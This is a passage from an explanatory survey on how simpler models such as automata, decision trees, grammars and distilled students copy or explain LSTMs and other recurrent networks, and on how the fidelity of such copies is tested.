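The copy beat both LSTMs on all four datasets. But Babiker and colleagues didn't train the same word-averaging classifier without an LSTM, so the LSTM's contribution to these scores is unknown. The LSTMs may also have been weak teachers, because the researchers didn't tune them.

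The copy is more doubtful as an explanation of the LSTM. The difference in accuracy on DBpedia means the copy can agree with the LSTM trained alongside it on at most 93% of texts, and with the LSTM trained alone on at most 76%. An average also ignores word order, so the copy can't distinguish "the film was good, not bad" from "the film was bad, not good", or show how the LSTM does so if it has learned to.

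Umili and Capobianco, in *DeepDFA*, removed the separate copy altogether. Their network is itself an automaton, with a matrix of transition probabilities $T_\sigma$ for each symbol $\sigma$:

$$h_t=h_{t-1}T_{x_t},\qquad T_\sigma=\text{softmax}(\theta_\sigma/\tau)$$

The vector $h_t$ gives the probability of being in each state after $t$ symbols, and the softmax makes every row of $T_\sigma$ add up to 1. Gradient descent fits the weights $\theta$ to strings labelled "accept" or "reject". The temperature $\tau$ starts at 1 and drops slightly after each pass through the data. If a state has two possible next states with scores of 1 and 0, their probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27 at temperature 1, but the first is above 0.9999 at temperature 0.1. By the end of training, each symbol leads almost certainly from a given state to one next state, and the network behaves as a DFA. A standard minimisation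 algorithm then merges redundant states.

Umili and Capobianco tested DeepDFA on the Tomita grammars and on random DFAs with up to 30 states. DeepDFA did better than an exact search method when the true automaton had more than 20 states or some labels were wrong. It was also more accurate than an automaton extracted from a trained recurrent network, and closer to the true size. These results are a strong argument against extracting the automaton from an LSTM if the aim is to recover the language, but they don't show what an LSTM trained on the same strings has learned.

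*Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (Ginn, Palmer and Hulden, 2026) kept the extraction step but changed the network to make extraction easier. A finite-state transducer is an automaton that writes output as it reads. For example, it can turn "run", preceded by tags for the third person singular present, into "runs". Ginn and colleagues trained a recurrent network to predict the output at every step, clustered its hidden states, and split any cluster that led to conflicting transitions.

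Ginn and colleagues also added a penalty on how much the network's weights can stretch differences between hidden states. If each step at least halves these differences, two states 0.8 apart will be at most 0.2 apart after the same two inputs, so states form tighter clusters. But such a network would also soon lose information about early symbols, so the strength of the penalty matters. They tuned it for each dataset.

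On forming inflected words, their transducers beat older learning algorithms in 21 of the 22 languages with reported scores. In Cebuano and Tajik, they matched transducers written by experts, but in Tagalog they got only 38% of words right, compared with 78% for the expert-written one. Each expert-written transducer took roughly 40 hours to make. The method did worse on pronunciation and historical spelling, perhaps because the network reads in one direction and can't use later letters.

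Ginn and colleagues avoided LSTMs partly because an LSTM's next hidden state also depends on its cell state, and partly because earlier work had found that it was harder to extract automata from them. Clustering the hidden and cell states together would address the first problem.

### The cost of changing the network

A network trained to be easier to copy differs from the one people would otherwise have used. Sometimes the difference shows in its accuracy, as with the penalised GRU on speech, but it can also be hidden. Tree regularisation relies on many networks predicting about equally well. Those networks can still work differently, so the tree for a penalised network may not help explain how an unpenalised one works.

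Someone who has yet to choose a model can compare a penalised network with a directly trained simple model and, as Rudin advises, use the simple one if it does well enough. But suppose a hospital has used an ordinary LSTM for a year, and a doctor asks why it rated a patient high-risk last month. Retraining with a penalty would produce a new model that calculates risk differently. To explain the original prediction, the hospital would need a simple model trained to copy the LSTM that made it.

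## What is lost when a simpler model replaces the LSTM?

A simpler student model trained to copy an LSTM usually loses some of its behaviour. The student may be unable to represent what the LSTM does, training may fail to find a match that the student could represent, or the behaviour may never appear in the training data. Knowing the cause helps in choosing a fix. More data can't help a student that is unable to count, and even a student capable of counting won't learn to do it if all the training sequences are too short to require it.

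### Counting without a limit

A DFA has a fixed number of states, so it can only count up to a fixed limit. *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) showed that an LSTM has no such limit but a GRU does. One of its examples is the language of strings with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as "ab" and "aaabbb".

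An LSTM can do the counting with one entry of its cell state. Suppose the forget and input gates are both 1, and the candidate is +1 for an a and −1 for a b. The entry then keeps its old value and adds the whole candidate, so on "aaabbb" it goes through 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 and 0. A final value of 0 means the string has as many a's as b's. The network also has to check that no a comes after a b, which takes only three states. These gate and candidate values are at the ends of their ranges, so training can reach and keep them fairly easily.

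A GRU updates its hidden state by a different rule:

$$h_t=z_th_{t-1}+(1-z_t)\tilde h_t$$

Each new value in a GRU's hidden state is a weighted average of the old value and a candidate between −1 and 1, so it stays in that range. To count to a thousand, the GRU would have to fit a thousand distinguishable values between −1 and 1, and finite precision limits how many are available. *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) proves that finite-precision GRUs recognise the same languages as DFAs. Finite precision also limits how far an LSTM can count, but in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 stays exact up to about 16.8 million.

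Suppose we copy an LSTM that counts perfectly with a DFA that handles up to ten a's. The DFA needs 11 states to record how many a's it has read, from 0 to 10. Once the b's begin, it needs 10 more to record how many b's are still to come, from 0 to 9. A reject state brings the total to 22. This DFA classifies every string of up to 21 symbols correctly but rejects every longer valid string, the shortest of which is 11 a's followed by 11 b's. Raising the limit to $N$ takes $2N+2$ states, so a limit of 1,000 takes 2,002, whereas a machine with three states and a counter handles every length.

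A test on random strings would almost certainly miss the difference. There are 4,194,304 strings of 22 a's and b's, and the DFA gets only one of them wrong.

Real LSTMs don't count perfectly. Weiss and colleagues trained LSTMs and GRUs with ten hidden dimensions on strings with up to 100 a's. On 1,000 test strings with up to about 200 of each letter, the LSTM was 100% accurate and the GRU 87.0%. The LSTM accepted valid strings with up to 256 of each letter, then began to reject them and accept strings with an extra b. The GRU was already accepting strings with an extra b at 39 a's, well within its training range.

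The LSTM made errors on long strings because its gates were not quite at their limits. If each *a* adds 0.99 to the count and each *b* subtracts only 0.98, the count is off by 0.5 after 50 of each. Neither simpler model matches the LSTM on all valid strings. The 22-state DFA rejects those with 11 to 256 of each letter, which the LSTM accepts. An exact counter also accepts these, but it accepts longer valid strings that the LSTM rejects.

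Counting is also useful outside artificial languages. Karpathy and colleagues found a readable cell in their character models that tracked line length, and a program that processes nested brackets has to track their depth. Weiss and colleagues point out that earlier work on sentence structures written with brackets used LSTMs rather than GRUs.

### Order, exact values and missing inputs

The hospital trees required flattening each patient's record into columns, which loses the order of the readings. An LSTM uses the same weights at every step, so what it learns about a sudden fall in blood pressure at hour 3 can also apply at hour 15. To detect such a fall anywhere in a 24-hour record, a decision tree needs separate splits for each of the 23 pairs of consecutive hours.

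Summary statistics can remove all information about the order of a sequence. The readings 1, 3, 2 and 3, 1, 2 have the same mean, minimum, maximum and last value, so a student model with only these summaries must give both the same output. Phrase lists lose order too, which is partly why they miss negations that fall outside their short phrases.

Most automata take symbols as input, so someone must first divide measurements into categories. If a blood pressure between 90 and 120 counts as "normal", the readings 118, 110, 102 and 94 all become "normal", and the steady fall is lost. In *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) describe this as a serious mismatch between automata and numeric data, because many natural rules depend on comparing values at different positions.

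Finer categories help, but they require more states. With 100 categories, a DFA that compares each reading with the one before needs about 100 states just to store the last category. If it also has to store the last peak and the last low point, it could need up to a million states, and it still can't detect changes within a category.

A student that learns only from the LSTM's yes-or-no answers can't copy its confidence, and it may also predict less accurately. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) found that image classifiers trained on only the teacher's top class gained less from distillation than those trained on its full probabilities, especially when training data was scarce.

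The student may also lack some of the LSTM's inputs, as the sepsis HMM did. Suppose the LSTM predicts a risk of 0.2 for patients who aren't on a ventilator and 0.6 for those who are. If the two groups are equally common and look identical in the student's inputs, the student minimizes its squared error by predicting 0.4 for everyone. Inputs that correlate with ventilator use would reduce that error.

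### When training doesn't find the match

A student often fails to match its teacher even when it could. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) tested this by training students on soft labels alone. The students had the same architecture as the teacher, so a student with the teacher's weights would match it exactly.

One of these tests used LSTMs that classified film reviews as positive or negative. The teacher was either a single LSTM or several LSTMs whose predictions were averaged, and the student was always a single LSTM.

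| Teacher | Teacher accuracy | Student accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One LSTM | 79.4% | 80.4% | 86.5% |
| Three LSTMs | 81.8% | 81.1% | 89.8% |
| Five LSTMs | 82.2% | 81.2% | 90.8% |

The student distilled from the single LSTM was slightly more accurate than its teacher but disagreed with it on 13.5% of reviews. Because there were only two possible answers, these figures imply that the student was right and the teacher wrong on about 7.3% of reviews, and the reverse on about 6.3%. The student therefore repeated only about 65% of the teacher's mistakes, even though it was an LSTM of exactly the same kind.

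Stanton and colleagues studied the cause of low agreement between student and teacher mainly by testing image classifiers. The student's size wasn't the problem, since a student as large as its teacher did badly and doubling the number of layers added only 2 or 3 percentage points of agreement. Altering the training images to give the student more examples helped only a little, and the best method reached 86% agreement. Using images the teacher hadn't been trained on gave about 85%.

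The main problem was that the students didn't match the teacher even on their training data. In one experiment, a student agreed with its teacher on 79% of the training images after 300 passes through the data and on 83% after 5,000. The researchers then started the student from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's final weights. Training still ended in a poor solution when the teacher's share was 25% or less. Agreement rose to nearly 100% when the share was 37.5% or more, so a good solution existed that training couldn't reach from an ordinary random start.

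Even when students agree with their teacher, the agreement may not come from copying, because two models that are good at the same task will agree on many cases anyway. Stanton and colleagues also trained students to copy a different teacher, and these students often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as its own students did.

Decision trees and automata learn differently from neural networks, so these percentages don't apply to them directly. But fitting a tree can also fail, even when a small tree could match the LSTM. Suppose an LSTM predicts a bad outcome when exactly one of two readings is high, and all four combinations of high and low are equally common. A tree with three splits can copy this perfectly, but the usual tree-fitting programs choose one split at a time, and neither reading alone helps predict the outcome. The first split therefore looks useless, and the program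 may stop before it finds the second.

### Does closer copying make a better predictor?

A closer match with the teacher doesn't always make the student more accurate. When Stanton and colleagues trained a student image classifier on more artificial images, it agreed more often with a teacher of the same size but became less accurate. A student that copies its teacher more closely loses any advantage it had over the teacher. With a stronger teacher made of three networks, agreement and accuracy both rose.

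Lanzillotta and colleagues examined how this depends on the amount of data. They trained pairs of identical students, one on a teacher's probabilities and the other on the true labels, using different fractions of the teacher's training data. On a set of images with 100 classes, the results were:

| Share of the teacher's data | Accuracy with true labels | Gain from distillation |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12.4% | 9.8 points |
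| 10% | 35.4% | 25.5 points |
| 40% | 65.7% | 8.8 points |
| 100% | 74.4% | 2.1 points |

In these experiments, students that gained more accuracy from distillation also tended to gain more agreement with the teacher. Lanzillotta and colleagues present this as revising the earlier conclusion, though agreement never reached 100% here either. The two results are fairly consistent, because a student with 10% of the data is much worse than its teacher and becomes more accurate by agreeing with it more, while a student with all of the data is already about as good as its teacher and has little to gain.

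The study covered images and language models but no LSTMs. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that distillation raised students' agreement with the teacher, but that this agreement was only weakly related to how well the students performed. It measured agreement by comparing the students' written answers with the teacher's, which may partly explain the difference.

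### Rare cases and long sequences

A student can match the LSTM on all of its training data and still differ from it elsewhere. Suppose the LSTM responds to a pattern that occurs in one patient in 1,000. In a group of 398 patients, the size of the 2015 hospital study, there is a 67% chance that nobody has it. Even if one patient does, an error on that patient adds very little to the student's average error, so training may do little to correct it.

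The same difficulty arises with sequences longer than those used in training. If the training strings have at most 21 symbols, the 22-state DFA and a true counter fit them equally well. A student trained on data from the first 24 hours of intensive care may predict poorly on the third day, however well the LSTM performs then.

Researchers can often fill these gaps by having the LSTM label made-up inputs, but the inputs have to be reasonably close to real ones. Stanton and colleagues found that adding random noise or unrelated images to the training data made students worse by every measure. Altered versions of real images were more useful, though harder to learn from. With the heaviest alterations, one student matched its teacher on only about 60% of its training images. Yet students trained this way agreed with their teachers on new images more often than some students that fit their training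 data better.

### Reporting the losses

Studies of distillation usually report how much of the teacher's score the student kept. Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, argues that they should also report what the student lost. A student with nearly the same accuracy as its teacher may give less reliable confidence estimates, handle unusual inputs less well or treat different groups of people less equally.

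Wang defines the loss for one such ability $c$ as an average difference between the teacher $T$ and the student $S$:

$$\Delta_c=\mathbb E_{x\sim D_c}\big[d_c(\phi_c(T,x),\phi_c(S,x))\big]$$

Here $D_c$ is a set of inputs on which the ability matters, $\phi_c$ is the behaviour to compare and $d_c$ measures the difference. For a hospital LSTM, $D_c$ could be patients with unusually long stays and $\phi_c$ the predicted risk. Suppose these patients make up 1% of all patients, and the student's predictions differ from the LSTM's by 0.30 on average for them and by 0.02 for everyone else. The average difference over all patients is 0.023, which is small despite the large error for long-stay patients.

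Wang proposes that each study include a "Distillation Loss Statement", in which researchers explain where the student will be used, which of the teacher's abilities matter there, how they tested those abilities, what the student lost and why that loss is acceptable. In one study of code models that Wang cites, tests with altered programs found differences in behaviour that accuracy had missed, in up to 62% of cases. Wang checked 50 papers on distillation but presents them as examples, not as a systematic survey.

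Wang's proposal is mainly about students that will replace their teachers, particularly language models. Wang accepts that some of a teacher's behaviour isn't worth keeping, but a student meant to explain an LSTM needs to reproduce its mistakes too. Such a student can also match the LSTM's outputs without arriving at them in the same way, which comparing outputs wouldn't show. Wang also acknowledges that some abilities are hard to define or measure.

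### Grammars and trees

Some students can represent more than a DFA or a decision tree can. A context-free grammar is a set of rules for building strings, in which a rule can refer to itself. Two rules are enough for matching a's and b's:

$$S\to ab,\qquad S\to aSb$$

Applying the second rule twice and then the first, starting from $S$, gives "aaabbb". Unlike the 22-state DFA, the rules cover every length, and they are much easier to read.

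Yellin and Weiss (2021), in *Synthesizing Context-free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks*, derive context-free grammars from the DFAs that L* produces. When a network has learned a nested language, L* proposes a series of DFAs that handle deeper and deeper nesting. For matching a's and b's, the DFAs for nesting limits of 1, 2 and 3 have 4, 6 and 8 states. Each adds the same small piece to the previous one. Yellin and Weiss's algorithm looks for a rule that describes this growth and converts it into a grammar.

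Yellin and Weiss's method for extracting a grammar from a network works for only some context-free languages. They also report that the networks became less accurate as nesting got deeper and matching brackets got further apart, and they suggest using the grammar to help the network classify strings. But the grammar doesn't reproduce the network's mistakes on deeply nested strings, so it misrepresents the network's behavior there.

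A context-free grammar can also be too weak to replace an LSTM. Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM on strings of a's, then b's, then c's, with equal numbers of each. The LSTM learned to use two counters and was 98.6% accurate on the test strings, but no context-free grammar can describe this language.

In 2021, Benoît Barbot and colleagues used trees to extract grammars from recurrent networks. They considered languages in which each symbol always opens a level of nesting or always closes one, as brackets do, or always does neither. *Learning of Tree Automata Applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (da Silva and Yovine, 2026) describes and extends the method. The method represents each string as a tree, in which every opening symbol branches into the contents of its pair and the matching closing symbol. A version of L* then learns a tree automaton, which works from the leaves up and gives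 each node a state that depends on its symbol and the states below it. The grammar's rules come from the automaton's transitions.

The original method assumes that the network rejects every string with unmatched brackets, so it never runs the network on one and would miss any that the network accepts. This assumption was harmless on the 15 test languages from the 2021 study, because every string with unmatched brackets was invalid in those languages.

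The original approach badly misdescribed a transformer trained to recognise balanced brackets. It produced a two-rule grammar that described balanced brackets perfectly, so anyone reading the grammar would conclude that the transformer had learned the task. But when da Silva and Yovine ran the transformer on the 78 unbalanced strings that had come up during the extraction, it accepted 33 of them.

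In the new version of the method, the tree automaton includes the transformer's answers on unbalanced strings. The transformer was tested on 12,001 such strings, counting repeats, and accepted 9,535. This isn't an error rate, because the strings were not a random sample. The new automaton had 53 states instead of 2, and most of the 259 rules in the resulting grammar were duplicates or could never apply. The paper describes work in progress and includes no LSTM, but if an LSTM also accepted unbalanced strings, the original method would hide that too.

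### Automata for numbers

A lattice automaton can take numbers as input because each transition covers a range of values instead of a single symbol. In *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025) build one from a record of a network's inputs, hidden states and outputs. They adapt Merrill and Tsilivis's method of merging states with similar hidden vectors. When transitions merge, their ranges widen to cover all the values involved.

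The tests covered the seven Tomita grammars and seven numeric versions, in which numbers from 0 to 10 replace one symbol and negative numbers down to −10 replace the other. The automata had one to four states and agreed with the networks on every test sequence. These results replace earlier ones affected by programming errors.

The networks were plain RNNs, not LSTMs, and the numeric tasks were only slightly harder than the originals. Only the sign of each number mattered, and the researchers gave the program the dividing line at zero. If the ranges are too wide, two sequences can fall into the same ranges but get different answers from the network, and the program has to start again with narrower ranges. A lattice automaton also can't compare one reading with another, so it doesn't solve the problem of detecting steadily falling blood pressure.

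A register automaton can make such comparisons. It has a few states and a few registers, each storing one input value to compare with later ones. To detect a fall, it needs only one register, for the previous reading. Hong and colleagues use three registers to recognise a rising share price, defined as one whose peaks and low points both get higher. The registers hold the last low point, the last peak and the previous price. The automaton accepts the sequence 0, −1, 5, 3, 7, 9, 6, 8 because its peaks (5 and 9) and its low points (−1, 3 and 6) both rise.

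The learning program uses only the network's answers, so it works with any classifier, including an LSTM. It also looks for small changes to the numbers in a sequence that would change the automaton's answer. When it finds one, it runs the altered sequence through the network. If the network's answer also changes, the program has found a real weakness in the network. Otherwise, it uses the example to correct the automaton.

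Hong and colleagues report high accuracy for the method on artificial languages and on images of handwritten digits fed in as sequences. The guarantee that the automaton matches the network is statistical and applies only to inputs like those in the sample. Checking also takes exponentially longer as the number of registers grows. The registers can store and compare values but can't add them, so the automaton can't calculate a patient's average blood pressure or count matching a's and b's.

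### Turning a network into a program

An ordinary computer program can count and do arithmetic. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) introduces MIPS, a method that turns small recurrent networks into Python programs. MIPS first looks for the smallest network that can do a task perfectly, then simplifies its weights and examines its hidden states. If the hidden states form clusters, MIPS tries to interpret each cluster as a set of bits or whole numbers.

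If a network's state is a single number that only takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, the gaps between the values are all multiples of 1.5. Each value is 1.5 times 1, 2, 4 or 5, plus 0.2, so the network is probably using those whole numbers. MIPS then lists how these numbers change with each input and searches for the shortest formula that fits. In a network that adds binary numbers, it found four clusters, which stood for two bits: the digit to output and the digit to carry.

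The researchers tested MIPS on 62 tasks with lists of numbers. It produced a correct program for 32, including 13 that the language model GPT-4 Turbo failed to solve from examples. It produced no correct program for the other 30, even though a network had learned each of them perfectly. The researchers left out every task that their networks couldn't learn perfectly, so the test doesn't show how well MIPS works on networks that make mistakes.

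MIPS would also be hard to use on larger networks. It interprets clusters as bits by trying every way of assigning bit patterns to them. Four clusters allow 24 assignments and eight allow 40,320, but sixteen allow about 21 trillion. The networks in the study had no LSTM gates, and the tasks used only whole numbers and bits. The state of an LSTM that processes blood pressure readings may not form such clear clusters.

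Even a correct program may not reproduce the LSTM's errors. MIPS rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number to that number, which helps it find simple formulas. The counting LSTM failed on long strings because some of its values differed from 1 by similarly small amounts, so a program that rounded those values would keep counting correctly where the LSTM fails.

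## How is it tested whether the copy behaves like the LSTM?

The most direct test is to measure how often the copy and the LSTM assign the same label to sequences that were not used to train either model or to choose between candidate copies. A high score can still mean very little if most of the sequences are easy.

### When almost every answer is no

Suppose an LSTM flags 50 of 1,000 patients as high-risk. A student that flags nobody agrees with it on 95% of patients. A second student flags 40 of the same 50 patients and 20 others. It has clearly learned something from the LSTM, but its agreement is 97%, only two points higher. Splitting the score by the LSTM's answer shows the difference:

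| Student | Overall agreement | When the LSTM flags a patient | When it doesn't | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nobody | 95% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Flags 60 patients | 97% | 80% | 97.9% | 0.71 |

The last column is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{a-e}{1-e}$$

Here $a$ is the actual agreement and $e$ is the agreement we would expect if each model flagged as many patients as it does now but chose them independently. For the second student, $e$ is 0.05 × 0.06 + 0.95 × 0.94 = 0.896, so kappa is 0.074 / 0.104, or 0.71.

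How closely a copy appears to match the LSTM depends on the test sequences. For the LSTM that recognised email addresses, Weiss and colleagues generated valid addresses with a program and made invalid ones by adding, removing, changing or moving up to nine characters. Half of their test strings were valid, so the k-means automaton that rejected every string agreed with the LSTM on only half of them. On random strings, which are hardly ever valid addresses, the same automaton would have agreed with the LSTM almost every time.

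Agreement can also vary with difficulty. A student that agrees with the LSTM on 99% of clear-cut patients but 60% of borderline ones still agrees on 91% overall if a fifth of patients are borderline. For nested brackets, difficulty depends on depth. Weiss and colleagues extracted two bracket DFAs from an LSTM whose training strings had brackets up to 11 deep. The DFA correct only to depth 3 still agreed with the LSTM on 94.19% of those strings, and the one correct to depth 8 agreed on 99.98%. Scoring each depth separately would show where each DFA starts to fail.

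### Testing the LSTM's mistakes

Two accurate models agree on most cases anyway, so the LSTM's mistakes are a better test of whether a student has copied it. Take a yes-or-no task with 1,000 cases, of which the LSTM gets 950 right, and two students that both agree with it 95% of the time:

| Student | Agrees when the LSTM is right | Agrees when the LSTM is wrong | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
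| A | 940 of 950 | 10 of 50 | 98% |
| B | 910 of 950 | 40 of 50 | 92% |

Student A is the better predictor, but it repeats only 20% of the LSTM's mistakes, while student B repeats 80%. The share of repeated mistakes isn't enough to show that a student behaves like the LSTM, because a student that got every case wrong would repeat all of the LSTM's mistakes.

An accurate LSTM makes few mistakes, so this part of the test is imprecise. If the copy reproduces 40 of the LSTM's 50 mistakes, the 95% confidence interval for the share it reproduces runs from about 67% to 89%. If the LSTM makes no mistakes on the test set, researchers have to look for them in other data.

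### Sequences outside the test set

The copy can be tested on sequences longer than those used to validate the network. Weiss and colleagues validated gated recurrent units (GRUs) on strings of up to 28 symbols, then compared each network with the DFA extracted from it on 1,000 random strings at each of several lengths, up to 1,000 symbols. Average agreement was at least 99.8% at every length.

Long random strings can be an easier test than short ones, however. For Tomita grammar 4, which forbids "000", about 49% of random strings with 10 symbols are valid, but only about 1 in 3,800 with 100 symbols. At that length, a student that rejects everything agrees with a perfect LSTM on 99.97% of strings. A useful test of long strings has to include valid ones, which usually have to be generated on purpose.

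Another option is to draw sequences from the student. Suppose the student gives a sequence a probability of 5%, while the LSTM gives it almost none. The sequence will hardly ever appear in real data or in samples from the LSTM, but it should appear about 25 times in 500 samples from the student. For this reason, the L*-style method for probabilities drew samples from both models.

Researchers can also search for disagreements, as DFA extraction does with its refined regions, or check a specific claim. For example, someone who reads an extracted DFA might conclude that the LSTM never accepts an email address without an @ sign. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) describes a way to check such claims on the network itself by combining L* with random tests. This method found misclassified inputs faster than random tests alone or checks on an already extracted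 automaton. It also often found families of related ones, because a loop in the automaton lets one part of a counterexample repeat any number of times.

### Whose mistake is it?

When an LSTM and a DFA disagree about a string, exactly one of them is wrong about the language. Researchers can tell which only if they know the correct answer, as they do for artificial languages. In the email test, the search found seven counterexamples:

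| Strings | LSTM | DFA | Correct answer | Which model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25.net, 5x.nem, 2hs.net | Accept | Reject | Reject | LSTM |
| @@y.net, 0ch.nom, 9s.not, @cp.net | Reject | Accept | Reject | DFA |

All seven are faults in the DFA as a copy of the LSTM. To describe the LSTM correctly, the DFA has to accept "25.net" too. Only the first three also show an error in the LSTM, and we couldn't distinguish them from the other four without knowing the language.

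Training a network on a known language also helps in checking the extraction method. Weiss and colleagues trained 54 networks on random regular languages, and for 36 of them, extraction produced exactly the DFA that defined the language. In one of the LSTM experiments, extraction stopped too early, with a two-state DFA that matched the network poorly.

### What random sampling can guarantee

A test without any disagreements gives an upper limit on how often the two models disagree. Suppose they disagree on at least a share $\varepsilon$ of sequences. The chance that $n$ independent random sequences all miss the disagreement is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, and

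$$(1-\varepsilon)^n\le e^{-\varepsilon n}\le\delta\qquad\text{if}\qquad n\ge\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

For $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both equal to 1%, $n$ is 4.605 / 0.01, which rounds up to 461. If 461 random sequences show no disagreement, we can be 99% confident that the models disagree on less than 1% of sequences. "99% confident" means that a student with a disagreement rate of 1% or more would pass this test at most once in 100 attempts. The number of sequences for other limits is:

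| Disagreement rate below | 95% confidence | 99% confidence | 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 93 | 139 |
| 1% | 300 | 461 | 691 |
| 0.1% | 2,996 | 4,606 | 6,908 |

Extra confidence is cheap, but a limit ten times lower takes ten times as many sequences. The size of the LSTM makes no difference.

This formula applies only when the test finds no disagreements, and most copies of LSTMs trained on real data disagree with the original far more than 1% of the time. For those copies, researchers can report the measured agreement rate with a margin of error. If a copy agrees with the LSTM on 90% of 1,000 sequences, the 95% margin of error is about 1.9 percentage points either way.

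L* complicates the guarantee because it proposes one DFA after another, and each test is another chance for a bad one to pass. If ten bad DFAs each face 461 random strings, the chance that at least one passes can be nearly 10%. Angluin's paper on L* deals with this by making each test stricter than the last. If the $i$-th test has a failure chance of at most $\delta/2^i$, the chances add up to no more than $\delta$, and the test needs

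$$n_i\ge\frac{\ln(1/\delta)+i\ln 2}{\varepsilon}$$

For the same 1% and 99%, the first test requires 530 strings, the tenth 1,154 and the hundredth 7,392. A test often uses fewer, because it can stop at the first disagreement. A DFA that disagrees with the LSTM on 10% of strings fails after ten strings on average.

Mayr and Yovine (2018), in *Regular Inference on Artificial Neural Networks*, applied this approach to neural networks. Their algorithm builds a DFA that is "probably approximately correct", meaning that, with confidence of at least $1-\delta$, the DFA and the network differ on less than a share $\varepsilon$ of sequences. The algorithm uses only the network's outputs, so it works for an LSTM. Because a network's language may not be regular, L* might never finish, so Mayr and Yovine can limit the number of states and the length of the strings it tries. If the algorithm stops at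 one of these limits, the DFA it returns has not passed the final test, and the guarantee doesn't cover it.

The same approach can test a single claim about a network. In *On-the-fly Black-Box Probably Approximately Correct Checking of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Mayr, Visca and Yovine learn a DFA for only the sequences that the network accepts and the claim rules out. If this DFA accepts nothing, exceptions to the claim are probably rare. If it accepts some sequences, it can serve as a readable description of the network's errors. *Property Checking with Interpretable Error Characterization for Recurrent Neural Networks*, by the same three researchers, develops this idea.

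All these guarantees cover only sequences drawn in the same way as the test sequences. On random strings of 100 symbols, the student that rejects everything would pass a 461-string test against a perfect LSTM for Tomita grammar 4 about 89% of the time. The guarantee would be true, since the two disagree on far less than 1% of such strings, but it would not show whether the student handles valid strings correctly. Drawing 461 strings that the LSTM accepts would give a separate guarantee for those, and this student would fail on the first string. Similarly, a test on one hospital's patients gives no guarantee for another hospital, where the mix of patients may differ.

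### Can a program prove that the two are equivalent?

Testing on sampled strings cannot rule out a small rate of disagreement between the copy and the LSTM. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, asked whether a program could rule out any disagreement. They studied recurrent networks that give every string a probability, and compared them with probabilistic and weighted automata.

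They proved that the problem is undecidable for one type of network, meaning that no program can answer it correctly in every case. These networks have a single hidden layer, unlimited numerical precision and the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Earlier work had shown that such a network can simulate any computer program, with one hidden unit that stays at 0 while the program runs and changes to 1 if it stops.

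Marzouk and de la Higuera connect this unit to the network's output. While the unit is 0, the network gives another "a" and the end of the string a 50% chance each, the same probabilities as a simple one-state automaton. If the unit ever changes to 1, the probabilities change too. The network and the automaton are therefore equivalent only if the simulated program runs forever. No program can decide for every program whether it runs forever, so none can always decide whether the network and the automaton are equivalent. It is also impossible to always calculate the distance between such a network and an automaton, because a distance of zero would mean that they are equivalent.

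Other versions of the problem are solvable but can take too long:

| Question | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Are the probabilities equal for all strings? | ReLU, unlimited precision | Undecidable |
| Are they equal for all strings up to a given length? | ReLU, unlimited precision | EXP-hard |
| Do they differ by more than $c$ for any string? | Probabilities add up to 1 | Decidable |
| Do they differ by more than $c$ for any string up to a given length? | Probabilities add up to 1 | NP-hard |

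"EXP-hard" means that the time needed grows exponentially in the worst case. Computer scientists know of no fast method for NP-hard problems and doubt that one exists.

The third question has a simple solution. For $c=0.01$, a program adds up each model's probabilities string by string until both totals exceed 99%. Every remaining string then has a probability below 1% in both models, so the two can't differ by more than 1% on any of them. Seven strings are enough for the one-state automaton above, but the number would be enormous for a model of English text. The method also requires that the probabilities add up to 1, which no program can check for every ReLU network.

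The proof for the last question uses an almost trivial network that has no memory and gives the same probabilities at every step. The difficulty comes from the automaton, which can follow many paths for the same string. Marzouk and de la Higuera argue that the result therefore extends to LSTMs and to networks with finite precision.

Their undecidability proof doesn't extend to LSTMs in the same way, and they leave open what happens with the sigmoid and tanh functions that LSTMs use. An LSTM on a real computer stores its state in a finite number of bits, so it has finitely many states, and a program could in principle compare it with a DFA completely. But an LSTM with 50 units has 100 state values, and at 32 bits each they allow up to 2^3200 combinations. Two DFAs are much easier to compare. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) points out that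 a program can do this in polynomial time.

These are worst-case results, so they don't rule out a proof for a particular LSTM, but they are why researchers rely on sampling and searching instead of a general equivalence checker.

### Exact conversion into a tree

For some networks, researchers can avoid the comparison by calculating the student directly from the network's weights. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) presents a method, RENTT, that does this for networks with piecewise linear activation functions, such as ReLU.

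A ReLU unit is either off and outputs 0, or on and outputs its input unchanged. Suppose a network has two inputs and one hidden unit that computes ReLU($x_1-x_2$), and the network outputs twice that value. The equivalent tree has one split, on whether $x_1$ is greater than $x_2$. If it is, the output is $2(x_1-x_2)$, and otherwise it is 0. With more units, the tree has one level for each, and every leaf contains the linear formula for one pattern of on and off units. The tree gives the same output as the network, apart from rounding.

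The problem is that the trees can get very large. A network with $n$ hidden units can have up to $2^n$ patterns, or 4,096 for 12 units. RENTT builds only the branches that occur in the available data, which reduced the trees for eight networks of this size to between 39 and 398 nodes. But the tree for a network with 96 hidden units that predicts forest types still had 7,638,684 nodes, about 13 per sample in the dataset. Both the network and the tree were 88% accurate. Monke and colleagues estimate that converting a network with 10,000 hidden units would take between 31 and 630 GB of memory.

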